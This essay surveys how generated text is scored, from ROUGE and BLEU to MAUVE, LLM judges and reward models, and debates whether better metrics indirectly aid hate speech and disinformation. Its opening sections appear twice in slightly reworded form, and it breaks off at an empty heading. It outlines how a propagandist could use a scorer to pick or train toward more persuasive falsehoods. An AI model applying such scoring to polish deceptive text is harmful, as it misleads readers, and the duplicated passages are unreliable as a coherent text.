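# Does better evaluation of generated text raise the risk of misuse? Hate speech, disinformation and the dual-use debate

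## How generated text is scored, and what dual use means

Natural language generation is the branch of computing concerned with programs that translate documents, summarize news, answer questions and, since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), produce almost any kind of prose on request. To tell whether one version of a program writes better than another, developers use an evaluation metric, a procedure that scores the quality of a text or of the system that wrote it. Metrics have their own research literature and yearly competitions, and some of the researchers involved worry that better metrics could indirectly help other people produce hate speech or disinformation.

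Generated text is hard to score because there is seldom one right answer to compare it with. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, noted that a sentence has many correct translations, which differ in word choice and order. Conversation is harder to score, since two good replies to the same remark can mean different things. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, call this the "one-to-many" problem and think evaluating a text is now often as difficult as generating it.

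### The kinds of scorer

Human ratings are the standard against which researchers measure other scoring methods. Raters may score a text on a scale, often of five points, or pick the better of two texts. Raters tend to agree more when picking, according to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020), but their choice doesn't show whether either text is good.

An example from *ROUGE*, Lin's 2004 paper on scoring summaries, can illustrate every kind of scorer. A person wrote "police killed the gunman", one program wrote "police kill the gunman", and another wrote "the gunman kill police". Any reader can see that the first program got the tense wrong and the second reversed who killed whom. Some translation raters use a protocol called Multi-dimensional Quality Metrics, which generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues,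 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Under those rules, the first program's sentence would probably lose one point and the second's five.

Human evaluation takes a lot of work. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of one summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours. For the 2026 round of WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 stretches of text that annotators marked as errors, across 48 systems. Developers can't repeat that work after every change to a program, so they want automatic scores.

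The oldest automatic metrics in common use count overlap with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, the metric Papineni described, computes what share of the one- to four-word sequences in a machine translation also occur in the reference, then penalizes translations that are too short. ROUGE instead computes what share of the reference appears in a machine's summary. Among its versions, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order (gaps allowed), and ROUGE-S counts all pairs of words that keep their order, however far apart.

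| Candidate, against "police killed the gunman" | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| police kill the gunman | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| the gunman police killed | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The first three candidates are Lin's; the last row applies the same formulas to a paraphrase. ROUGE-2 gives the same score to the sentence with the wrong tense and the sentence that names the wrong victim, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. BLEU doesn't separate them either, because both match the reference on three words out of four, one adjacent pair out of three, and nothing longer. ROUGE-L and ROUGE-S do separate them. But the paraphrase, which most readers would accept as correct, comes last in every column.

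One fix is to compare meanings instead of spellings. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches words by their contextual embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word using the surrounding text. "Officers" and "police" get similar lists, so the paraphrase gets credit for the match.

Learned metrics are trained to score text. *BLEURT* (2020) starts from a pretrained language model, trains it on a large amount of synthetic data, and then fits it to a few thousand human ratings. COMET, a learned metric for translation, uses the source sentence as well as the translation and the reference. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) describes a form of COMET that predicts a quality score directly. How such a metric would score "the gunman kill police" depends on the ratings it was trained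 on. If raters marked down reversed roles often enough, the model may learn to do the same without an explicit rule.

An LLM judge needs no ratings and often no reference. The user writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model returns a score or a preference. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), a team building a translation system tells the model to act as an "expert, impartial bilingual translation evaluator", shows it two candidates, and tells it to disregard their order and length. Such a judge should have little difficulty with the two sentences about the gunman.

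A reward model also predicts a rating or an outcome for a text, but developers use its score to train or steer a generator. Suppose a reward model gives "police kill the gunman" a score of 0.8 and "the gunman kills police" a score of 0.1. Training then adjusts the generator to make sentences like the first more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one method companies use to refine chatbots, usually works this way.

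A toxicity classifier estimates how hateful or abusive a text is, not how well it reads. It would probably give similar scores to all the sentences in the table, including the one that reverses the facts. It may also give a low score to a polished lie about a shooting, though it should score a clumsy, misspelled insult highly.

### Testing a metric against human judgment

Papineni proposed judging a metric by how closely its scores correlate with human judgments. Researchers still use the same basic procedure, though the details have changed. People rate a set of texts, the metric scores the same texts, and the researcher computes how closely the scores match the ratings.

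Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau uses only their order. It is the number of pairs of texts on which metric and raters agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need extra rules). Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree. For example, a rater might rank the paraphrase first, "police kill the gunman" second and "the gunman kill police" last, while ROUGE-L ranks the paraphrase last and keeps the other two in order. They agree on one pair of three, so ROUGE-L's pairwise accuracy is 0.33 and its tau is −0.33.

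On real data, Papineni reported correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 between BLEU and human judgments for translation into English from four languages. But in 2020, *BLEURT* said that BLEU and ROUGE "may correlate poorly with human judgments". *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) supports this for Esperanto. The learned metrics COMET and MetricX agreed best with human raters, while BLEU was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto.

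The largest recent comparison, by Lavie and colleagues, gave less clear-cut results. It tested 48 scorers on translations in 16 language pairs. The system-level test measured whether a scorer ranked whole translation programs in the same order as the raters did, and the segment-level test measured whether it correctly ranked different translations of one passage. On the system-level test, GPT-4.1, used as an LLM judge, scored 0.849, against 0.770 for BLEU and 0.709 for a 2022 version of COMET. (A control that received only the source text scored 0.509, so a useless scorer would get about half.) On the segment-level test, BLEU scored 0.543, COMET 0.539 and GPT-4.1 only 0.489. The organizers had not expected the old metrics to do so well. They suggested that harder and longer passages and a wider range of languages might have contributed, but they did not settle the question.

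Different metrics can also give conflicting scores to the same text. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.008 between a GPT-4.1 judge and a COMET variant over the same paragraphs translated from English into Bhojpuri. I would therefore be careful with the phrase "a better metric".

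## How generated text is scored, and what dual use means

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write. These programs translate documents, summarize news and answer questions, and since the arrival of large language models (LLMs) they can produce almost any kind of prose on request. To find out whether one version writes better than another, developers use an evaluation metric, a procedure that scores the quality of a text or of the system that wrote it. Research on metrics has its own literature and yearly competitions, and some of the researchers involved worry that better metrics could indirectly help other people produce hate speech or disinformation.

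Scoring text is hard because there is seldom one right answer to compare it with. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, pointed out that a sentence has many correct translations, which differ in word choice and order. Conversation is harder to score, since two good replies to the same remark can mean different things. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, call this the "one-to-many" problem and think evaluating a text is now often as difficult as generating it.

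### The kinds of scorer

Human ratings are the standard against which researchers measure other scoring methods. Raters may mark a text on a scale, often of five points, or pick the better of two texts. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) write in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that picking sometimes produces more agreement among raters, but it doesn't show whether either text is good.

*ROUGE*, Lin's 2004 paper on scoring summaries, compares a sentence written by a person, "police killed the gunman", with two programs' versions, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". The first version gets the tense wrong, and the second reverses who died. Some translation raters use a protocol called Multi-dimensional Quality Metrics, in which they generally deduct one point for a minor error and five for a major one (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task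 on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Under those rules, the first version would probably lose one point and the second five.

Human evaluation takes a lot of labor. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation, at the scale of one summarization contest, would take more than 3,000 hours of work. For the 2026 round of WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 stretches of text that annotators marked as errors, across 48 systems. Developers cannot repeat that work after every change to a program, so they want automatic scores.

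The simplest automatic metrics measure overlap with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, the metric Papineni described, computes what share of the one- to four-word runs in the machine's translation also occur in the reference, and penalizes translations that are too short. ROUGE instead computes what share of the reference occurs in the machine's summary. Among its versions, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order (gaps allowed), and ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, however far apart.

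| Candidate, against "police killed the gunman" | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| police kill the gunman | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| the gunman police killed | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The first three candidates are Lin's, and the last row applies the same formulas to a paraphrase. ROUGE-2 gives equal scores to the sentence with the wrong tense and the sentence with the wrong victim, because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. BLEU also scores them equally, because both match the reference on three of four words, one of three adjacent pairs, and no longer sequence. ROUGE-L and ROUGE-S give them different scores. The paraphrase comes last in every column, although most readers would accept it as correct.

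One fix is to compare words by meaning instead of spelling. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches words by their contextual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in context. "Officers" and "police" should get similar lists, so the paraphrase gets credit for the match.

Learned metrics go further by training a model to score text. *BLEURT* (2020) starts with a pretrained language model, trains it on a large amount of synthetic data, and then fits it to a few thousand human ratings. COMET, a learned metric for translation, uses the source sentence as well as the translation and the reference. One version predicts a quality score directly, according to *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025). How such a metric would score "the gunman kill police" depends on the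 ratings it was trained on. If raters marked down reversed roles often enough, the model may learn to do the same without an explicit rule.

An LLM judge can work without new ratings, and often without a reference. The user writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model returns a score or a preference. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), a team building a translation system tells the model to act as an "expert, impartial bilingual translation evaluator", gives it two candidate translations, and tells it to ignore their order and length. A current model should have little difficulty with the two sentences about the gunman.

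A reward model also predicts a rating or an outcome for a text, but developers use its score to train or steer a generator. Suppose a reward model gives "police kill the gunman" 0.8 and the reversed sentence 0.1. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce sentences like the first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one method companies use to refine chatbots, typically works this way.

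A toxicity classifier estimates how hateful or abusive a text is, not how well it reads, so a clumsy, misspelled insult should still score high. The classifier has no reference to check the text against, so a polished lie about a shooting may score low, and reversing the facts about the gunman need not change the score much.

### Testing a metric against human judgment

Papineni proposed judging a metric by how well it predicts human judgment, as measured by correlation. The details have changed since then, but the basic procedure is the same. People rate a set of texts, the metric scores the same texts, and the researcher computes how closely the ratings and scores agree.

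Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the number of pairs of texts that the metric and the raters rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need extra rules). Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs ranked the same way. For example, a rater might put the paraphrase first, "police kill the gunman" second and "the gunman kill police" last. ROUGE-L puts the paraphrase last and keeps the other two in order. It matches the rater on one pair of three, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.33 and its tau is −0.33.

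Papineni reported that BLEU scores correlated with human judgments at 0.94 to 0.99 for translation into English from four languages. By 2020, *BLEURT* started from the premise that BLEU and ROUGE "may correlate poorly with human judgments". *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that the learned metrics COMET and MetricX agreed best with human raters, while BLEU's agreement was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto.

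A much larger comparison gave less consistent results. Lavie and colleagues tested 48 scorers on translations in 16 language pairs. They checked whether each scorer ranked whole translation programs in the same order as the raters did, and whether it correctly ordered different translations of a single passage. On whole programs, GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge reached 0.849, against 0.770 for BLEU and 0.709 for a 2022 version of COMET. A control that received only the source text, not the translation, got 0.509, so a useless scorer would get about half. On single passages, GPT-4.1 got only 0.489, below BLEU at 0.543 and COMET at 0.539. The organizers were surprised by how well the old metrics did. They suggested that harder and longer passages and a wider spread of languages might be part of the reason, but they did not settle the question. WMT (2026) has since continued the task, with more weight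 on judging translations in context.

Metrics can also disagree with each other. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports almost no correlation (−0.008) between a GPT-4.1 judge and a COMET variant scoring the same paragraphs translated from English into Bhojpuri. A "better metric" is one that agrees more closely with particular raters on particular texts. The raters at WMT were marking translation errors and were not asked whether a text would persuade or deceive.

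### Reporting a score and acting on it

A developer can run a metric on finished text to report a score in a paper, which leaves the text unchanged. The same metric can also affect what readers get. The program might produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n selection, or the score might serve as the reward in training. Celikyilmaz and colleagues mention both uses as ordinary practice, writing that researchers use automatic metrics to track daily progress and to optimize their systems.

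Tuning a system against a metric makes that metric less trustworthy for reporting the system's quality. When Lavie and colleagues repeated their ranking with only the translation systems that were highly unlikely to have been tuned against metrics, COMET's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's hardly changed (0.770 to 0.769), presumably because few developers now tune against it. The organizers warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. If developers optimize a generator too far toward an imperfect score, its text can stop improving or get worse, a failure known as overoptimization.

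### Two definitions of dual use

In export control, dual use refers to goods and technology with both civilian and military applications. Language researchers borrowed the term and changed its meaning in different ways.

*The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* (Hovy and Spruit, 2016) applies the term "dual use" to research that is not meant to cause harm but has "unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". Analysis of writing style can establish who wrote a historic text or expose an anonymous dissident. Techniques for detecting fake reviews can help to generate them. A tool that handles non-standard language poorly can reinforce the idea that only the standard form is correct.

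In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) drew on a survey of people in the field to define dual use more narrowly, as "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed without harmful intent". This excludes unintended secondary harms, such as a translation system that treats men and women differently because its training data did. It also excludes work whose primary use is already harmful; their example is predicting whether offenders will reoffend. The definition also leaves out what they call sanction, meaning harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a government penalty for breaking rules on the use of a technology.

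Kaffee and colleagues' claim that the 2016 definition leaves out malicious reuse seems wrong, or at least ungenerous. Hovy and Spruit list censorship and fake reviews, which are deliberate acts whose consequences are unintended only by the researcher. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, reads the 2016 definition as the broader of the two, which fits Hovy and Spruit's examples better.

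The choice of definition affects which uses of a metric count as dual use. Both definitions cover a propagandist who takes a metric built to rank news summaries and uses it to pick the most fluent of fifty false stories. If a metric gives low scores to dialect and generators trained on it stop writing dialect, only the broad definition covers the case.

Most of the harms at issue here are deliberate. Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a sexual orientation, though the legal definition varies by country. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motive of the person sharing it. Disinformation is such content spread in order to deceive, and "fake news" is disinformation that imitates journalism. Someone who invents a shooting and posts "Police killed the gunman" is spreading disinformation, while a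 neighbor who believes the post and repeats it is spreading misinformation. Because the wording is identical, no score computed from the text alone can separate the two.

Some researchers argue that better metrics lead to better generators, which help everyone who uses them, including people who spread hatred or lies. Others answer that a metric does not generate text, and that the risk comes from the generator and whoever runs it.

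## The case that better metrics indirectly help misuse

Researchers who raise this worry usually give it two or three sentences near the end of a paper, and most of the reasoning stays implicit. Written out, it runs:

1. Developers improve what they can measure.
2. A metric that agrees better with human readers therefore leads developers to build generators that write better.
3. A better generator writes better for everyone who can use it.
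4. Some of those people want hate speech or disinformation.

So some hateful or deceptive text ends up better written than it would have been without the metric. The difference might be too small to notice, and the metric's good uses might far outweigh the harm.

### Two routes from a score to a harmful text

On the slow route, a metric helps a whole field. Researchers publish it, developers use it for a year or two to choose between designs, and the generator they release is somewhat better. A propagandist can then use that generator to write a false story about a shooting without running the metric.

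On the fast route, the propagandist runs the scorer themselves, either to pick the best of several outputs or as the reward in training their own generator. Picking the best of fifty versions of the story could take an afternoon, and it doesn't depend on anyone else's progress.

Both definitions of dual use cover the fast route, but only the broad one clearly covers the slow route, where the propagandist reuses the generator rather than the metric. On the slow route, the company that releases the generator can also train it to refuse some requests, whereas a propagandist on the fast route can run the scorer on their own computer, where nobody else can intervene.

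### How a metric steers a field

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measures how far a generator's writing, taken as a whole, is from human writing. The method uses about 5,000 human passages and 5,000 machine passages. A language model computes an embedding of every passage, and a clustering algorithm uses the embeddings to sort the passages into 500 groups. P is the set of proportions of human passages that fall into each group, and Q is the same for the machine passages.

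The two can differ because the machine writes things people wouldn't, such as the same sentence over and over, or because it never writes some of the things people do. To capture both, MAUVE compares P and Q with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) log [P(j) / R(j)],

summed over the groups j. This is zero when P and R are identical, and it grows when P puts weight on groups that are rare in R. Each λ gives a point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R)), where c is a fixed constant, and MAUVE is the area under the curve through those points. A generator whose passages fall into the groups in human proportions scores 1.

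A metric like MAUVE can change which text-generation settings developers choose. When GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, always picked the most likely next word, it repeated itself and scored 0.02 on MAUVE. Sampling words at random according to their probability scored 0.88, and sampling only from the more likely words scored 0.94. Human raters also preferred the text from restricted sampling to the text from unrestricted sampling. Generation perplexity, a common older metric, ranked the repetitive text above the text from unrestricted sampling, so a developer who relied on it could have picked the worse setting.

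Pillutla and colleagues also compared their scores with the accuracy of classifiers that try to tell machine text from human text. For generated news, the correlation was 0.96, and text with a higher MAUVE score was harder to tell from human writing, which is a property a propagandist would want. In their impact statement, they acknowledge "the risks of rewarding systems that try to mimic humans" and urge others to work on detecting machine text, but they don't mention who might exploit the mimicry. Elsewhere they promote MAUVE as a way to improve generators, saying that metrics drove progress in computer vision and that they hope MAUVE will do the same for text. MAUVE belongs to the slow route because it compares thousands of passages at once and doesn't score individual stories.

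*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) deals with images and is one step further from the harm. It presents a test for metrics that score how faithfully a generated image follows its prompt. The test has 165 sets of images, and the images in each set share a prompt but contain increasing numbers of errors. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, an image without fruit has one error, and an image with a blue shirt and no fruit has two. A good metric should give the image with two errors the lower score.

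In their impact statement, they argue that the test will steer work on metrics, the metrics will guide work on image generators, and people can use image generators to produce misinformation. They write that any work that improves the generators "necessarily drives a small amount of both positive and deleterious impact". "Necessarily" is too strong, since a test that developers ignore has no such effect. But they do say how large they think the effect is, which few others do.

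More recently, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced a metric in *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* that hides some of the words in a text, has a model guess them, and records how badly the model does as more words are hidden. On a collection of summaries, adding this signal to an LLM judge raised the correlation with human ratings of relevance from 0.31 to 0.35. They write that metrics "influence which generation systems are trusted, iterated on, and ultimately deployed". The argument that metrics indirectly help misuse relies on this influence, then adds that propagandists will use the resulting systems. The misuse Liu, Zhao and colleagues warn about is that someone might take a good score as a guarantee that a text is factually correct. They mention neither hate speech nor disinformation.

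### When the measure itself is bad

If developers improve what they measure, a bad measure should also be able to do harm. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) make this case against the One Billion Word Benchmark in *No News is Good News*. The benchmark is a collection of sentences from 2011 news articles that researchers use to compare language models. Models are scored by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next word. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

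Ngo and colleagues argue that a developer who optimizes for low perplexity on the benchmark's news sentences gets a model that writes in the style of news "without any regard for factuality", which is roughly what a producer of fake news wants. Some of the sentences also contain words from blocklists of offensive terms. The benchmark's makers shuffled the sentences, so it is hard to check whether an article was using those words itself or reporting someone else's use of them. Because a model scores better when it predicts these sentences well, Ngo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark encourages models that are better at generating toxic text.

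The point about toxicity is weaker than it sounds. Suppose one word in a thousand belongs to a toxic sentence, and a model learns to give those words 2.7 times their former probability. The average of −log p then falls by about 0.001, which lowers perplexity by about 0.1 percent. That gain is probably too small for anyone to tune a model for it. The point about news style is stronger, because every sentence in the benchmark comes from a news article.

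Ngo and colleagues trained small models on web pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020. The models with later data did worse on the benchmark, whose news was by then out of date. But the researchers didn't measure whether tuning a model to the benchmark makes it better at writing fake news or abuse.

Their critique relies on the same premise as the worry about metrics, and it also supports better evaluation. If a poor benchmark pushes models toward news prose with no basis in fact, a benchmark that penalizes false statements should push them toward accuracy, but researchers have to build it first. The effect on misuse depends a good deal on which quality a new metric captures. A metric for how natural a story sounds is useful to everyone, including people who want to deceive, but those people have less use for a generator that developers tuned to avoid false claims.

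### When the scorer trains the writer

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) built the kind of system that the fast route needs, though for ordinary purposes. They work on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. An actor model writes a draft, a critic model comments on it, and the actor revises. An LLM judge then reads the whole exchange and scores it from 1 to 10. The exchange scores well only if the comments identify a real weakness, the actor follows them, and the text improves in that respect.

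The critic writes four different comments on each draft, and training makes it more likely to write comments like those that scored above the average of the four. The actor then trains on pairs of drafts and better revisions to learn to write the better version on the first try. After three rounds, the actor's score on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, rose from 72.33 to 76.72. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the output of a simpler version of the method 42 times and the untrained actor's output 3 times.

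This loop does not depend on what the text is for. The actor and the critic are small enough to run on a single good graphics card, and anyone can download them and the larger model that acts as judge. Kim and colleagues write that their method could improve the "fluency, persuasiveness, or apparent helpfulness of undesirable outputs", and add that such risks "are not unique to our method". They filtered unsafe prompts out of their training data, but someone who wanted hateful text would skip that step.

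A propagandist would mainly have to change the prompts and the judge's instructions, perhaps asking the judge whether a revision would convince a doubtful reader. Reward models that learn from human ratings could be misused in the same way, because someone could pay raters to choose the more persuasive lie or the more hurtful insult. Experiments would be needed to measure how much more persuasive the text would become.

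The amount of computation a metric needs also matters, since training may call a scorer many thousands of times. Saxon and colleagues mention training rewards as one use for image metrics, and they favor ones that need little computation for that purpose. CLIPScore, a simple measure of similarity between image and prompt, scored 71.4 on their ordering test, where 100 is perfect. The best metric scored 79.6 but needed roughly a million times as much computation. Someone who wants a training reward might well stay with CLIPScore.

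### Stating the worry and denying it

Leiter, Nguyen and Eger (2022) say in *BMX* that people could use better generators for hate speech and fake news, but that evaluation "does not carry a risk itself".

BMX improves an existing metric by working out which words affected its score. Suppose a program translates "Ich habe einen Hund" (I have a dog) as "I have a cat", and a metric gives the translation 0.6. BMX alters the words of the input and measures how the score changes, which gives each word an importance value. The value for "cat" is low. BMX then combines these values into a single number and blends it with the original 0.6. On one collection of summaries, this raised the average rank correlation with human ratings by 0.087. On translations, the average gains were below 0.01.

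Leiter and colleagues can be right that the metric "itself" poses no risk, and the worry can still be valid. The worry is that better metrics lead to better generators, which can then be misused.

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents a metric that lowers the score of a text that confuses a sentence with its negation, and a tool that adds or removes a negation in any sentence. The authors see no ethical concern with the metric, partly because developers can use it to train better models. The tool could turn "police killed the gunman" into "police did not kill the gunman", and the authors accept that someone could use it to spread misinformation, though they expect metrics like theirs to help detect the changes.

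This assessment is one-sided. If better models count as a benefit of the metric, any harm people do with those models should count against it. The omission probably matters little in this case, because a model that handles negation correctly is mostly just more accurate.

The denial is least convincing in *CaM-Gen* (2020), which presents a method for steering text toward a target such as clicks. Its ethics statement acknowledges that people could misuse the method for fake news, "the same as any text generation system". It then denies that the method makes the problem worse, on the grounds that it changes syntax and surface features but not the topic. But someone who makes up news already has a topic and might want help with wording that gets more people to click.

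### The weakest step

Some people clearly want hateful or deceptive text. Access to good generators is uneven because companies can refuse requests, but the models in Kim and colleagues' experiment are free to download. The doubtful part of the argument is that a better metric leads to a better generator.

A generator's score can improve without its writing getting better. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment with MAUVE and several variants of it. The researchers took 5,000 human-written texts, kept half as the reference, and deleted every "a", "an" and "the" from the rest. The damaged texts still scored better than the output of the largest GPT-2 model. Shortening the texts to a third of their length worsened the scores more than deleting the articles did. The researchers add that insensitivity to surface errors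 such as missing articles may even be an advantage, now that generators rarely make grammatical mistakes. A developer who optimized heavily for such a score could end up with strange prose. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) warns of a related dual use, in which people cheat in an evaluation with tricks such as copying the source text, which would corrupt a leaderboard without helping a propagandist.

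Even where a scorer improves the text, a better scorer may add little. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a large general-purpose model with no special training as a critic raised the actor's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 75.41, about 70 percent of the total gain. The new training method for critics added 0.55 points, and letting critic and actor adapt to each other added 0.76. But on a test of open-ended questions, the untrained critic accounted for only about a quarter of the gain, though scores there varied a lot between runs.

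Defenders of evaluation research can also point out that people who build text generators make similar disclaimers. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) introduces a new way of generating text, and in its impact statement describes the potential for disinformation as "inherited from text generation broadly" and not qualitatively new. If that reasoning excuses a generator, it excuses a metric even more strongly, especially under the NeurIPS conference rule, reproduced in *Express Language Modeling* (2026), that authors should point out harms to which their work has a "direct path". But small risks can add up across many papers, even when each team accurately reports that its own share is small.

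A better reply to the concern that metrics slowly aid misuse by improving generators is to weigh the benefits of that improvement against its harms. Suppose a metric improves generators by an amount g, and each unit of improvement brings benefits B and harms H. The net effect is g × (B − H). As long as the metric improves good and bad uses alike, it affects only g. If better generators do more good than harm, then so does the metric. If they do more harm, the objection applies to all research on text generation, and there is little reason to single out metrics.

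This reply fails on the fast route, because someone who runs a scorer over fifty false stories produces harm and no benefit to offset it. A new metric matters in that case only if it helps the person pick a more effective lie than they could with the scorers they can already download.

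## The case that evaluation research carries no risk of its own

Researchers who see no risk in their evaluation methods usually say so in only a sentence or two. Four arguments could support them: a metric doesn't generate text, any harm depends on other people's choices, one metric contributes too little to matter, and better evaluation does more to expose harmful text than to polish it. These arguments lead to different conclusions, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

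### A metric writes nothing

The metric ROUGE takes two texts and returns a number, so nobody can use it to generate a false story about a shooting. If a propagandist uses a metric to pick the best of fifty drafts, that choice adds at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit per letter, so a hundred-word story holds around 500 bits, and nearly all of them come from the generator.

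Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026) take this position about images in *RA-ClipScore*. Their metric checks whether generated pictures have the same attributes, in the same places, as the pictures the generator learned from. To look for eyeglasses, for example, it compares each patch of an image with a description that includes eyeglasses and one that excludes them. With it, they found that the image generator BigGAN consistently drew electric guitars at about 45 degrees, while guitars in real photographs had more varied poses.

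The paper checklist for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, includes a question on whether authors discuss the good and bad effects of their work on society. Lu and colleagues answered no, explaining that they were not proposing a new generative model and that a method for analyzing such models is "unlikely to have direct negative societal impact". Like Leiter and colleagues' claim about evaluation "itself", this answer does not rule out indirect harm, and Lu and colleagues also write that understanding a generator's failures "can guide improved training strategies".

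The count of bits also understates how much selection can help. If only one draft in fifty would convince a doubtful reader, finding that draft is a large part of the work. The limit of 5.6 bits does not apply when a generator is being trained, because it then receives many thousands of scores.

Some newer evaluators do write text. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on four skills: commenting on a response, comparing two responses, rewriting a response to correct it, and rating another model's comments. In one experiment, InternLM2-20B-Chat corrected faulty answers with the help of comments from different sources. On math and coding questions, 7 percent of its corrections were right when the comments came from a weak critic, 10 percent when it used its own comments, and 50 percent when GPT-4 had drafted the comments and people had revised them. GPT-4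 had the correct answers to those questions when it drafted the comments, which probably explains much of the jump. On tasks such as translation and chat, the average score for corrections rose from 5.7 to 7.5 out of 10.

Lan and colleagues marked the NeurIPS checklist question about societal impact as not applicable, which under the guidelines means the work has no such impact. That answer is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they call critique crucial for helping models improve themselves and for keeping AI systems in line with "ethical standards".

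### Harm depends on other people's choices

On the slow route, a metric contributes to a hateful text only through the actions of developers, a company and a propagandist, any of whom could decide not to act. Ethics and law often treat a free and informed act as breaking the link between an earlier contribution and a later harm. Someone who sells paper to a stranger isn't usually to blame if the stranger prints hateful leaflets on it. The researcher who built the metric is even further from the harm than the paper seller, because the researcher never met the propagandist.

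This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't show that there is no risk. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to use a text generator for propaganda. A generator with ten million users will then have about a hundred who want this, and its makers can predict that even though each of those users is free to behave better.

The argument also weakens researchers' claims to credit for the benefits of their work. *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen et al., 2026) presents another metric that hides words and has a language model guess them. Its broader impact statement lists "higher-quality generated text" as a benefit, and the paper elsewhere suggests using the metric as a training reward. The statement also lists three risks: developers may chase the score at the expense of quality, someone may produce poor text that scores well, and the metric may inherit biases from its underlying model. None of these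 involves a person using the better text to deceive. But the benefit depends on developers choosing to use the metric, just as that harm does. A defender could reply that the researchers intend only the benefit, which matters for judging them but doesn't change what is likely to happen.

### One metric contributes too little

The figures in *DiffScore* can show how small a typical advance is. On translations into English from seven languages, the tuned version of the metric reached an average Kendall's tau of 0.356, against 0.342 for an older metric called BARTScore. Leaving ties aside, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so the new metric ranked 67.8 percent of pairs the way human raters did, and the old one 67.1 percent. That is seven more pairs in every thousand. (The gain was larger for text written from data records, where the average correlation rose from 0.240 to 0.310.)

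A difference of seven pairs in a thousand would rarely change which of two designs a developer chooses. If it did, the better design might improve the text slightly, and the improvement would reach a propagandist along with hundreds of other people. Nobody could trace a particular false story back to the metric. Without DiffScore, the developer would have used BARTScore or something similar, so the marginal risk comes only from the difference between the two metrics.

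For the slow route, this is the most convincing of the four arguments. It supports the conclusion that the risk from one paper is tiny and may not deserve a paragraph in every paper. It doesn't show that the risk is zero, and small risks can add up across many papers.

The argument is much weaker for a scorer suited to a particular harmful purpose. If a propagandist chose stories using a reward model trained on records of which false stories readers believed, it would be easy to identify the scorer that helped.

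### Better evaluation protects readers

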